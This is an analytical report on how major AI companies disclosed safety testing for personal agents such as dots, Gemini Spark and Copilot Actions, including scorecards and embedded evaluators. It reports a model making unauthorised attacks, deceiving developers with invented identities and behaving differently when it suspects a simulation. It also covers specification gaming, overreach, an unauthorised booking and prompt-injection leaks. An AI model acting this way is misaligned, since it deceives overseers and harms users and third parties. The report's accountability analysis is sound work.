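But a card for the model can't cover everything that matters in the product. Dots add a memory, connections to thousands of apps, unprompted research, Custom Rules and a separate check on actions. A model could do well in each of OpenAI's tests and still cause trouble when it combines an old note about a user with a new message from a stranger. The check on actions could also make a dot considerably safer than the model alone. Only tests of the whole product would show which effect is larger.

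OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card for dots. The recent documents on its *Deployment safety* page include cards for an image generator, a live model and a cybersecurity model, but none for dots, although an earlier card or an addendum could contain some of the missing results. The company may see no need for one because dots use a model it had already documented, whereas ChatGPT agent was a new model as well as a new product. The White House commitments arguably have the same gap for new products that use existing models.

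Readers in 2025 could therefore consult one document about the agent being sold, but in 2026 they have to combine the model's technical card with a description of the product's safeguards and guess how well the model and safeguards work together.

### Complaints about testing in 2025

OpenAI had faced criticism over its testing before it released either agent. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, after previously giving them months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

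OpenAI's reply is reasonable for some kinds of test. A computer can try thousands of planted instructions in an afternoon, and giving it a month would add little. Automation helps less with an agent that works for weeks and remembers what it reads. To learn whether a dot will misuse a detail from an email it read three weeks earlier, testers must wait three weeks or simulate them convincingly. People also need time to think of failures that no existing test covers.

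The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who said it was "not a frontier model", so it would not have a separate card. That is a poor rule for agents, because even a fairly weak model can do damage if it has access to a mailbox.

These reports are too old to show how long OpenAI tested dots. GPT-6 Astra had been public for only 26 days when OpenAI launched dots on it, but employees and early testers may have used both for much longer. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is also better evidence of the company's attitude in late 2026 than newspaper reports from the year before.

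### How much the cancellation reveals about dots

A bad safety result can stop a launch at OpenAI, at least for its most capable models. Before September 2026, a sceptic could say that the company's safety tests had never prevented it from selling anything important. That month, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI gave up a planned October release, citing its own test results, even though competitors were eager to win its customers. It had also slowed the previous Astra in August.

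But the model OpenAI held back wasn't going to be used in dots, so dots needed to pass on its own merits. On the same day as the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published worrying results about GPT-6 Astra, the model dots uses. Jackson reports that in the institute's simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews and sent malicious code to open-source projects.

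Those findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests, in which the same model never went after the bait. The tests differed, and a model can behave well in one situation and badly in another. The institute also found that the model often seemed to recognize that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still considered the behavior concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked even targets it had described as real. A dot arranging a dinner works in a very different setting, with other safeguards, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model that stayed within its instructions in a few of its developer's tests will do so everywhere.

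Constant use also makes rare faults more likely to affect a particular person. If GPT-6 Astra exceeded its instructions once in every 10,000 actions, the chance of a problem in a session of ten actions would be about 0.1%, which most people would accept. A dot that takes 500 actions a day would take 15,000 in a month, and the chance of at least one problem would rise to about 78%. The separate check and the approval step should stop many of these problems, but OpenAI would have to measure how many. A model that is safe enough for occasional use in ChatGPT may need to be hundreds of times more reliable before it can manage someone's affairs all month.

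## Google and Microsoft: previews, experimental labels and gradual access

Google and Microsoft introduced their agents under labels such as "beta", "preview" and "experimental". These labels warn users that a product is unfinished, and companies often combine them with limits on who can use it. But a company can treat a label as a reason to postpone what it promised to do at release. In 2025, critics objected to such a delay by Google with a language model it launched before it offered a personal agent.

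### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model, but did not publish a model card, Google's name for a system card. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the card was still missing, apparently in breach of promises Google had made at the White House and at international meetings. Google said it had tested the model and that a report was "forthcoming".

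By 9 May, Google had published and updated a model card. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that the company publishes one detailed technical report per model family, and that the next would come only after the 2.5 series left preview and became generally available. That report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, about 12 weeks after the launch.

The complaint continued after the report came out. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing the model without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). In an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI, they wrote that the launch set "a dangerous precedent" and asked Google to clarify its commitment. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban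 Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights.

The dispute is about whether a preview that the public can use counts as a release. If it does, Google released the model in March and published its safety information weeks late. If a release means general availability, as the schedule in Google's card implies, the detailed report arrived roughly on time.

The White House commitments support criticism of Google's delay more clearly than the later Seoul commitments, which the parliamentarians cited in their letter. The White House commitments call for a report on each major public release of a model more powerful than those already on the market, and Fortune judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. In ordinary English, a company has publicly released a model once the public can use it. The Seoul commitments require companies to be open about how they carry out their promises, but set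 no date for reporting on a particular model.

Google could have published a short card in March and added to it later, since it says in its card that it may revise cards as it improves a model. There is a practical case for delaying a long report, because engineers may change a preview every few weeks and the report could describe a version that nobody uses any more. But the danger doesn't depend on the label, since a person looking for help with a weapon could have used the preview in March just as easily as the finished product in June.

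The exception for a small group of trusted testers in Google's current safety framework would not cover a preview open to everyone.

Labels matter even more for agents. Someone who reads a mistaken answer from a chatbot in preview has usually seen the label, but someone who receives a misdirected email from an agent in preview hasn't seen it or agreed to take part in a test.

### How Remy probably became Gemini Spark

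In spring 2026, Google was testing an agent code-named Remy with its staff. Internal material described it as a 24/7 personal agent for work, school and daily life, according to The Decoder. It would monitor relevant activity without being asked and learn the user's preferences.

At about the same time, Particle News reported that text in a test version of the Google app described an agent that could send messages, share documents and make purchases. The text called the feature experimental and warned that it could make mistakes or expose data. It told users to supervise the agent's tasks on a dashboard and not to rely on it for legal, medical or financial actions.

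Later in May, Google announced an agent called Gemini Spark at its annual developer conference. Spark is very probably the public name for Remy. Google had declined to comment on Remy, but it announced Spark within weeks of the reports and described it as a "24/7 personal AI agent".

Spark runs in Google's cloud and keeps working after the user closes their laptop. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) suggests using Spark to check credit card statements each month for hidden subscription fees, or to search an inbox for deadlines from a child's school. Spark ran on Gemini 3.5 at launch.

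| Date in 2026 | Who could use Google's agent |
|---|---|
| Early May | Google employees, if Remy was Spark |
| Week of the announcement | Trusted testers |
| By 29 May | Adults in the United States with an AI Ultra subscription |
| From 24 July | AI Pro subscribers in the United States, and Ultra subscribers in most other countries |

Thurrott (2026) reproduced Google's 29 May post announcing that Spark was available. Spark was at first restricted to Ultra, Google's most expensive plan. Gizmodo reported that Google was cutting Ultra's price to $200 a month and adding a $100 Ultra tier. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Gemini Spark is no longer restricted to Google’s priciest Ultra tier* that Spark reached the $20 Pro plan in July. Spark was still unavailable in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Nigeria, according to Sharma (2026) in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as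 Google broadens access*.

Spark's rollout was much slower than that of Muse, which went from private testing to every American adult in one step. Google had about eight weeks to learn from Ultra subscribers before it lowered the price of entry, but it is hard to tell how far the schedule depended on what it learned. In the same announcement, Google said that trusted testers would get Spark that week and that it planned to give it to Ultra subscribers the next, so the testers could hardly have found much before Google named the date. Google could still have postponed the beta if they had reported something serious, and staff had probably been using the agent for some time.

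Google also planned to expand what Spark could do during the rollout. Within weeks, the agent was to act through outside services such as OpenTable and Instacart. Over the summer, it was to gain control of the user's browser and the ability to work with files on a Mac. Testing Spark in May on tasks such as summarising school emails would have revealed little about how it behaves when it orders groceries or clicks through a hotel's website.

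### What Google told Spark's users

Spark is off until the user turns it on, and the user chooses which apps it can reach. Google says Spark is "designed to ask you first" before high-stakes actions, such as spending money or sending an email. Duke University (2026) says such tasks require the user's explicit confirmation. Google's wording is weaker because it describes what the designers intended, so it could still be true if Spark sent an email without asking.

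Duke also reports that in the business version, each task runs in its own temporary virtual machine, and no data carries over to the next session. This should stop a planted instruction from surviving in the machine after a task ends, but the instruction could still do harm during the task, for example by getting Spark to copy a client's details into a web form.

Google also suggests that users actively supervise Spark's tasks, especially sensitive ones, according to Beebom's *Google Announces Gemini Spark, Bringing Personal 24/7 Agentic AI to Everyone*. The advice is sensible but conflicts with the main reason to use Spark, which is that it works while the user does something else. Checking 20 tasks a day for three minutes each would take an hour. Most people would probably check the first few tasks carefully and then stop. Reading credit card statements, one of Google's own examples, is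 a sensitive task that Spark is supposed to repeat every month without a reminder.

The announcement of Spark contains no error rate, test results or reference to a system card. Google says elsewhere that it red teams its most advanced systems, including those that use agentic AI and personal information, but a customer deciding whether to connect a mailbox to Spark needs the results for Spark itself. The beta label should make those results easier to publish, since few people expect an unfinished product to work perfectly.

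### What Google disclosed about Gemini 4 Argon

Google published much more about the safety of its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September, Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that cybersecurity defenders got the model first. This gives them time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use a similar model.

*Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon to AI Pro and AI Ultra* (Li, 2026) reports that Google began offering Argon to Pro and Ultra subscribers in the Gemini app on 13 October. The same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Subscribers therefore had safety information on the day the rollout began, whereas users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had waited weeks for it.

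Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long, follows the company's safety framework and assesses risks from weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It includes independent testing in several of these areas. According to the report, Argon does not significantly speed up AI research as a whole, although AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

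The alignment assessment is the most relevant part for agents. It examines "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means satisfying the literal terms of a task while missing its purpose. An agent told to keep the wedding trip below $900 might do so by leaving out the return flight. Overreach means doing more than the user authorised, such as cancelling Friday's meeting to make room for the trip. OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra two weeks earlier, partly because of this kind of fault, so it is good that Google gives the subject its own section.

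Like OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the report covers a model, not an agent built on it. Its tests of misuse safeguards include attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, but an attacker who hides an instruction in a hotel listing might want only a copy of the user's last ten emails. If Google runs Spark on Argon, Spark's users would still need to know how often the complete agent follows such hidden instructions.

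### How Microsoft introduced agents in Windows

Microsoft placed more restrictions on its agents. In October 2025, it announced Copilot Actions, an agent that operates a PC by clicking, typing and scrolling. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) promised to keep the feature off by default and to add more detailed security and privacy controls before making it broadly available. In November, the company began giving it to Windows Insiders, volunteers who try early versions of the operating system.

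Windows 11's agentic features require a setting called "experimental agentic features", which only an administrator can turn on. A message then warns that Microsoft is still testing the features and that they may affect the PC's "performance or security", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Agentic Features Comes With Security Risks*.

Microsoft's support page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), is unusually frank about the risks, saying that AI models may "hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs". It also warns that prompt injection through documents or parts of an app's display could cause an agent to send out the user's data or install malware. An earlier version told people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*. By December,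 the wording was slightly gentler, recommending that people read the information and understand the implications.

The warning that an agent might install malware is honest, but few people could act on it without knowing whether this happened once in a hundred tests or once in a million. Some may refuse a useful tool out of excessive fear, and others may accept a serious risk because every new program seems to come with a warning.

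Each agent gets its own Windows account and works in a separate session that Microsoft calls an agent workspace. SecurityWeek explains that the separate account restricts which folders the agent can open and makes its actions easier to tell apart from the user's. Because of this setup, someone who tries to shut down a PC while Copilot Actions is working may see a warning that another person is still using it.

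Microsoft says the workspace is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations while still isolating the agent. Muse, dots and Spark run in the cloud, so a fault there won't necessarily reach the user's laptop. An agent in Windows runs on the machine that holds the user's files, which makes the boundary between the agent's account and the user's especially important.

### What administrators and users can control

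At first, turning on the setting let agents read and change files in six common folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures. Users could withdraw that access only by turning the whole setting off. By 5 December 2025, newer test versions required the user's consent before an agent could use the folders. For each agent, the user could choose to always allow access, never allow it or be asked every time.

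Microsoft promised finer controls and added one within weeks, while only volunteers had the feature. This is good evidence that it used the preview to improve the product. The control could still be finer. Each choice covers all six folders, so a user who wants an agent to open a wedding invitation in Downloads must also let it into Documents, where many people keep tax returns and contracts.

Administrators can also limit which apps an agent can open by installing them only for particular people. By default, an agent can open any app available to everyone on the PC. Windows asks for permission before an agent uses a connector, which links it to an app or a system tool. Under Microsoft's principles, an agent must never have more rights than its user, and its permissions should be specific and limited in time.

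Some of these principles are still goals. Microsoft says Windows should be able to check an agent's actions against a log that reveals tampering. It also says users should approve all requests for their data and all actions taken. The option to always allow access to the folders is looser, because the agent can return to them without asking again. This may be a reasonable way to avoid constant requests, but if so, Microsoft should describe the goal in less absolute terms.

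Once an administrator turns on the setting, it applies to everyone who uses the PC. If a parent enables it on a family computer, a teenager with an ordinary account could start using agents without having seen the warning. This arrangement makes more sense in an office, where the employer is responsible for the computers and can train its staff. For households, Microsoft could ask each person to turn the feature on separately.

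### Who bears the risk and what ends a preview

| | Google's Spark | Microsoft's agents in Windows, as of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries the risk during the preview | Subscribers, whom Google advises to supervise sensitive tasks, and the people Spark contacts | Everyone who uses the PC, after one administrator accepts a warning |
| What comes before wider access | Google's decision to open the next subscription plan or country | More security and privacy controls |
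| Whether the company has published the condition | It announced dates and plans, but no result that Spark had to achieve | It promised more controls, but gave no complete list and no required test result |

Both companies leave users to do much of the work of preventing harm. That is fairer in Microsoft's preview, because Windows Insiders have volunteered to try unfinished software and an administrator must first find the setting that turns it on. Spark's first users also had to opt in, but they had paid for a subscription to a finished product, and many probably saw early access as a benefit rather than a test.

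People who receive messages from these agents bear some of the risk under either arrangement. A company could reduce this risk by preventing preview agents from taking actions that affect others, for example by letting them draft emails but not send them. Google's approval step has a similar purpose, but it depends on a busy user noticing errors such as a wrong address.

Microsoft's condition for wider access is the easier one to check, because anyone with a test version of Windows can see whether the company has added a control, as it did for the six folders. But Microsoft could keep its promise by adding one more menu and declaring the feature ready, even if agents still obeyed planted instructions as often as before. A limit on how often agents obey such instructions in testing would protect users better, because Microsoft could meet it only by making the agents safer.

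Google may have expanded Spark to the Pro plan in July because the results were excellent, because it judged that it had enough computing power, or because it expected Meta and OpenAI to launch rivals soon. An outsider would have seen the same announcement in each case. Google could have removed the doubt by publishing a short note with the number of tasks Spark had completed, the serious faults Google had found and the limit it had set for them.

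A company can fairly call an agent a preview to lower expectations about how well it works. Testers can reasonably put up with slow replies, missing features and a PC that won't go into sleep mode. But the label doesn't make a leaked document less harmful, and it is a poor reason to delay safety information. The first users accept the most uncertainty, so they have the strongest claim to what the company already knows about the agent's faults, even if the full report has to wait until the product is finished.

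## Independent scorecards of what companies disclose

Companies scatter safety information about their agents across system cards, support pages and blog posts. Several research groups have compiled it into scorecards. The AI Agent Index examines individual agents, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the AI Safety Index and a study of the White House commitments score whole companies. All four depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so they are better at showing what a customer can find out than how safe a product is.

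### How researchers compiled the AI Agent Index

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, compared the list with other directories and consulted two experts on Chinese products.

To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task with little supervision and cope with vague instructions. It also had to pursue a broad goal through at least three tool uses without help, and be able to change things outside the conversation. Finally, it had to meet at least one test of importance. Either the agent had attracted at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, or its developer was worth at least $1 billion, had signed the Seoul commitments, or belonged to certain other groups of leading AI companies.

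Finally, members of the public had to be able to use the agent for general tasks without programming skills. This rule excluded internal products and limited pre-releases, so a company can keep an agent out of the index for as long as only a small group is testing it. The final list has 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 products that businesses use to automate their work.

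For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, which makes 1,350 in total. The fields cover the product, the company behind it, the technical design, the user's control over the agent, its dealings with websites and other people, and its safety. One field records which actions need the user's approval, for example, and another whether the agent tells people that it is an AI. Eight fields concern safety:

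- guardrails against harmful actions
- containment, such as a virtual machine
- the kinds of risk the developer tested for
- the results of its safety tests
- testing by outsiders
- benchmark scores
- bug bounties
- known incidents

Seven of the paper's authors each covered particular fields for all the agents, which should make the entries more consistent than if each person had covered a few agents. A second author reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion.

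The researchers relied only on public information, such as manuals, policies and demonstrations, and on corrections from the developers. They opened accounts where they could to look at an agent's interface, but they ran no experiments. An entry may therefore record that an agent asks before buying something, even though the researchers never tried to trick it into buying without asking.

On 12 December 2025 the team sent each company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% responded in any way, and the paper reports four substantive replies out of 30. The deadline ran through the winter holidays, which probably reduced the response rate. Still, the companies included some of the richest in the world, and each had only a few spreadsheet rows to check.

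### What the researchers could not find

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with 17% of all 1,350 fields. Business products had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, and chat applications had the smallest, at 44%.

The AI Agent Index found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Its *Further Details* page compares these four with the 13 agents it considers to have frontier levels of autonomy. The index found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents it covers, and no information about outside testing for 23. Nine agents had published benchmark scores for their abilities, often without any safety results.

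One of the eight safety fields, known incidents, makes the total look slightly worse than it is, because an empty field may mean there were no incidents to report. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, which was possible only because it had an incident to list, a cyber espionage campaign. Eight agents had known incidents or reported security concerns. If the other 22 agents account for 22 of the gaps, leaving out this field would reduce the total to 113 gaps in 210 fields, or 54%, which would hardly change the main finding.

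Some other fields relate to problems that later arose with Muse. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. The buyer who travelled to collect Matt Robb's keyboard lacked this information. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests to websites, which lets a site confirm where a request came from. Four agents that could work by themselves had no documented way for the user to stop them.

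According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, disclosure is "dangerously lagging". The index is good evidence that disclosure lags behind the agents' abilities, but weaker evidence of danger, because an agent with no published tests may or may not be safe.

### The entries for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta

The version of the *2025 AI Agent Index* presented at a computing conference in June 2026 lists five products from OpenAI, three from Google, one from Microsoft and none under Meta's name. Each product has its own page on the index's website. The table uses the pages for *ChatGPT Agent*, *Codex*, *ChatGPT*, *Gemini*, *Gemini Enterprise* and *Copilot Agents*. The *Copilot Agents* page covers agents that businesses build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The other three products are OpenAI's Atlas browser and AgentKit, and Google's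 Gemini CLI.

| Product | Safety fields with some information (of 8) | Safety tests listed | Outside testers named | Known security problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 7 | Tests of the agent, including prompt injection | SecureBio | None found |
| Codex | 6 | Tests of the agent, including destruction of data | Irregular | None found |
| ChatGPT | 7 | Tests of the GPT-5 model | SecureBio, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and METR | A flaw involving its memory |
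| Gemini | 6 | Tests of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model | None | None found |
| Gemini Enterprise | 3 | None found | None | Prompt injection that could leak data |
| Copilot Studio | 5 | Red teaming of a related product, Microsoft 365 Copilot | None | A flaw that could disclose information |

OpenAI published the most, but the number of filled fields obscures a large difference between its products. ChatGPT and ChatGPT Agent both have information in seven fields, but the results for ChatGPT Agent describe the product people use, while those for ChatGPT describe the model inside it. Even the outside testing of ChatGPT Agent covers only part of what a customer would want to know. SecureBio examined biological risks, so its work doesn't show how often the agent makes mistakes such as booking the wrong flight.

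Google's disclosures vary more between products. Gemini's page lists detailed tests of the underlying model for weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Gemini Enterprise can act in Gmail, Google Drive and other business tools, but the researchers found no safety tests for it. In June 2025 someone reported to Google that hidden instructions could make the product leak data without the user clicking on anything. Google provides a filter that looks for prompt injection and sensitive data in this product. An administrator could use published results to judge how many attacks such a filter misses.

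Microsoft reports "extensive red team testing" and hires outsiders to look for ways into its systems. The page the researchers cite does not include the findings but directs readers to a separate portal. The researchers found no information about guardrails or containment for Copilot Studio. For Microsoft's consumer agents, by contrast, the Windows support page describes both the separate workspace and the ways an attacker might defeat it.

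None of the 95 candidates was a Meta product, but the index includes Manus, an agent that Meta agreed to buy in the last days of 2025. Manus tied for last place, with information in only one of the eight safety fields. This result doesn't measure Meta's own disclosure, because Meta had no part in what Manus published before the deal. Fortune (2025) reported that Manus had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue eight months after its launch, which suggests that customers weren't insisting on safety documents.

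The AI Agent Index still listed its 2025 edition as current in June 2026, and no newer edition appears to have come out by early December, so it doesn't cover Muse, dots or Spark. The old entries are also a poor guide to the new products. For example, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent with memory turned off, which the index lists as a safeguard, but dots have memory.

### Three scorecards that grade companies

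In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published a study of the White House commitments. They wrote a scoring guide based on the eight commitments and looked for public evidence that each signatory had kept its promises. The companies averaged 53%, though their promises differed slightly because the White House changed the wording on which models the commitments covered when the second group joined. The researchers considered nothing published after 2024, so the scores predate ChatGPT Agent.

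*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 as the index's third edition, measured how open companies are about their foundation models, the large models on which other products depend. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Companies tended to publish test results for their models' abilities and risks, but few gave enough detail for someone else to repeat a test. Few also reported whether the test questions had been in the training data, which can raise a model's score without making it more capable.

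The researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes all four platform companies, and all five came in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. They also disclose that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. They were right to disclose the move, which shows that people who grade these companies may later work for them.

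The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgment. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, it collected public documents and news reports about nine companies and sent each company a survey. Seven volunteer experts then graded the companies, which did not include Microsoft, on 37 indicators in six areas. The reviewers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford.

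| Area | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI fell from the C+ it received in the previous edition, missing another by 0.02 points. Meta rose from a D and moved from sixth place to fourth, but it was only 0.02 points above the boundary for a D+. Some of these differences are therefore smaller than the letter grades suggest. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers.

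The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

The grades cover far more than products. Under current harms, for instance, the reviewers considered the companies' growing military work, which matters a great deal to the public but has no bearing on whether an agent will send a parcel to the right address. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns readers not to treat the scores as certifying how safely a model performs in use. The July edition also predates Muse, dots and OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

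### Why the scores can disagree

A company could do well on one of these scorecards and badly on another without either being wrong, because they measure different things. The AI Agent Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues assess whether companies kept particular promises, as far as public documents show. The panel behind the AI Safety Index judges how good a company's conduct is.

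Suppose a company has promised to publish its results on prompt injection. It finds that its agent obeys planted instructions in 5% of tests, publishes the figure and releases the agent anyway. It would earn credit for disclosing the result and for keeping its promise, but an expert panel might still give it a poor grade for releasing an agent that attackers could fool so often. Now suppose a rival's agent obeys planted instructions in only 0.1% of tests, but the rival has promised and published nothing. The rival would get no credit for disclosure and have no promise to keep, and the experts would have little to judge it on. A customer would be safer with the rival's agent but would have no way to know that.

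Survey answers can also change a grade. The Future of Life Institute announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) that five companies first answered the survey for the previous edition. A company can influence the panel by explaining its internal procedures in the survey, but the same answers would come too late to affect a study limited to documents published by a certain date.

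The scorecards also cover different things. Google DeepMind got a B- for sharing information, one of its best grades, while the AI Agent Index contains almost no safety information about Gemini Enterprise. Both can be accurate, since a company may write a long report on its leading model and very little about a business product built on it. The company's grade alone would mislead someone choosing an agent for an office.

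A researcher who counts documents may give a vague statement the same credit as a detailed one. Experts can tell the two apart, but a different panel of seven might have graded the same evidence more generously. The institute asks its reviewers to justify their grades, so readers can see whether a low grade reflects a missing document or a disagreement about what good conduct requires.

### Whether silence means that nobody ran a test

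Companies run many tests that they never publish, such as Microsoft's red teaming of Copilot. They have legitimate reasons for discretion, since a detailed account of how a defence fails could help an attacker. Staufer and colleagues accept that their method may miss internal work. They write "none found" when they found no information, and "none" only when they confirmed that something does not exist.

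Readers can infer more from an empty field if companies usually publish good results. Suppose 50 of 100 developers have reassuring test results and the other 50 have bad results or none. If 40 developers in the first group and 10 in the second publish something, 50 are silent, and 40 of those have nothing reassuring to show, so silence would be a serious warning. If only 15 in the first group publish instead, the silent developers include 35 with reassuring results and 40 without, so readers can infer very little from any one developer's silence.

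The agents in the index look more like the second case, because internal safety results were missing for 25 of the 30. The developers had a month to point out anything the researchers had missed. An empty field doesn't prove that a particular company was careless, but customers can't use an unpublished result, even a good one, to decide whether to connect a mailbox.

### Whether a company can score well without being safer

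A bug bounty counts as much as a set of test results in the eight safety fields. Muse would do fairly well, with at least four fields filled, compared with three for Gemini Enterprise. Meta has described its guardrails and its virtual machines and runs a bug bounty, which would fill three fields, and news reports of incidents would fill another. Meta has not published a figure for how often Muse makes a mistake.

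Staufer and colleagues describe a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general principles but choose which evidence to release. A scorecard could encourage this. If large companies mainly want to avoid the bottom of the ranking, as Wan and colleagues suspect, they may publish whatever fills an empty field with the least effort.

A description without results still has some value. Meta wrote that Muse asks before it buys anything, which made an employee's report of an unauthorised Airbnb booking evidence against a specific statement. The Future of Life Institute also hopes that public comparison will push companies to improve. That may have happened at Meta, which rose two places after rewriting its framework in April. The reviewers noted the framework's new rules on loss of control, although they judged the industry's efforts in that area "entirely inadequate". The scorecard's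 influence is hard to determine because Meta had several other reasons for the rewrite, including a more capable model and new laws.

### Whether tests of the model should count

The AI Agent Index treats safety work on a model as separate from safety work on an agent. The platform companies could reasonably object, since they make their own models and spend heavily on testing them. If training makes a model better at ignoring planted instructions, every agent that uses the model should benefit.

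Staufer and colleagues reply that an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and rules. They are right that model tests cannot replace tests of the agent. The gap between OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and the features of dots later illustrated this.

In practice the rule is less strict than it sounds, because the pages for ChatGPT and Gemini list tests of the underlying models and refer readers to the models' system cards for full results. The rule mainly affects the headline figure of four agents with their own safety evaluations. By the researchers' count, seven agents had system cards of some kind. A fairer summary might therefore be that about four agents had published tests of the agent, another three had tests of the model only, and 23 had neither. Counting model tests would improve the results only for a few products from the largest developers.

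## Outside evaluators who are given access

The scorecards had to be based mainly on what companies published. Companies have given other outsiders more access, letting them test unreleased models, read internal records or question staff. Three such arrangements took shape in 2026: OpenAI's embedded assessments, a pilot that METR ran with four companies, and US government testing of models before release.

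| | OpenAI's embedded assessments | METR's pilot | US government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators see | Selected models, training records and tests, and in some cases staff | Each company's most capable internal models, and private information about their use | Leading models, up to 30 days before release |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI and each assessor agree on it | METR, within what the companies agree to share | Not public |
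| Who can block publication | OpenAI can request redactions | Each company, for its own non-public information | Not public, but the government has withheld details of the framework |
| Who pays | Transluce and METR take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs | METR takes no fee; companies have provided access and computing | Not public |

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

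Outside evaluators used to test a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do serious harm inside a company long before the public can use it. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine by sending questions to a model. Apollo says final tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

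OpenAI's earlier contracts also required testers to get written approval before publishing, according to excerpts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The output of unreleased models and the contract terms were confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results.

Outsiders could still influence OpenAI's work under those terms. When it released the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it asked outside experts to review its method for estimating the worst a malicious user could do with them. OpenAI changed the method in response to some of their recommendations and explained why it did not adopt the others.

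On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field, and Anthropic had already announced a similar plan. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations set out conditions for such access in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. They also said that no frontier company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. The letter cites posts by Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft in favour of embedding evaluators, but none by anyone at Meta.

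OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), they include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a security flaw, since early publication would help attackers. There is less reason to delay a finding that the company's tests are inadequate, because customers may be relying on those tests to decide whether to use a product.

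### What OpenAI's four assessors do

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The groups may receive resources including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Each group's access depends on its task.

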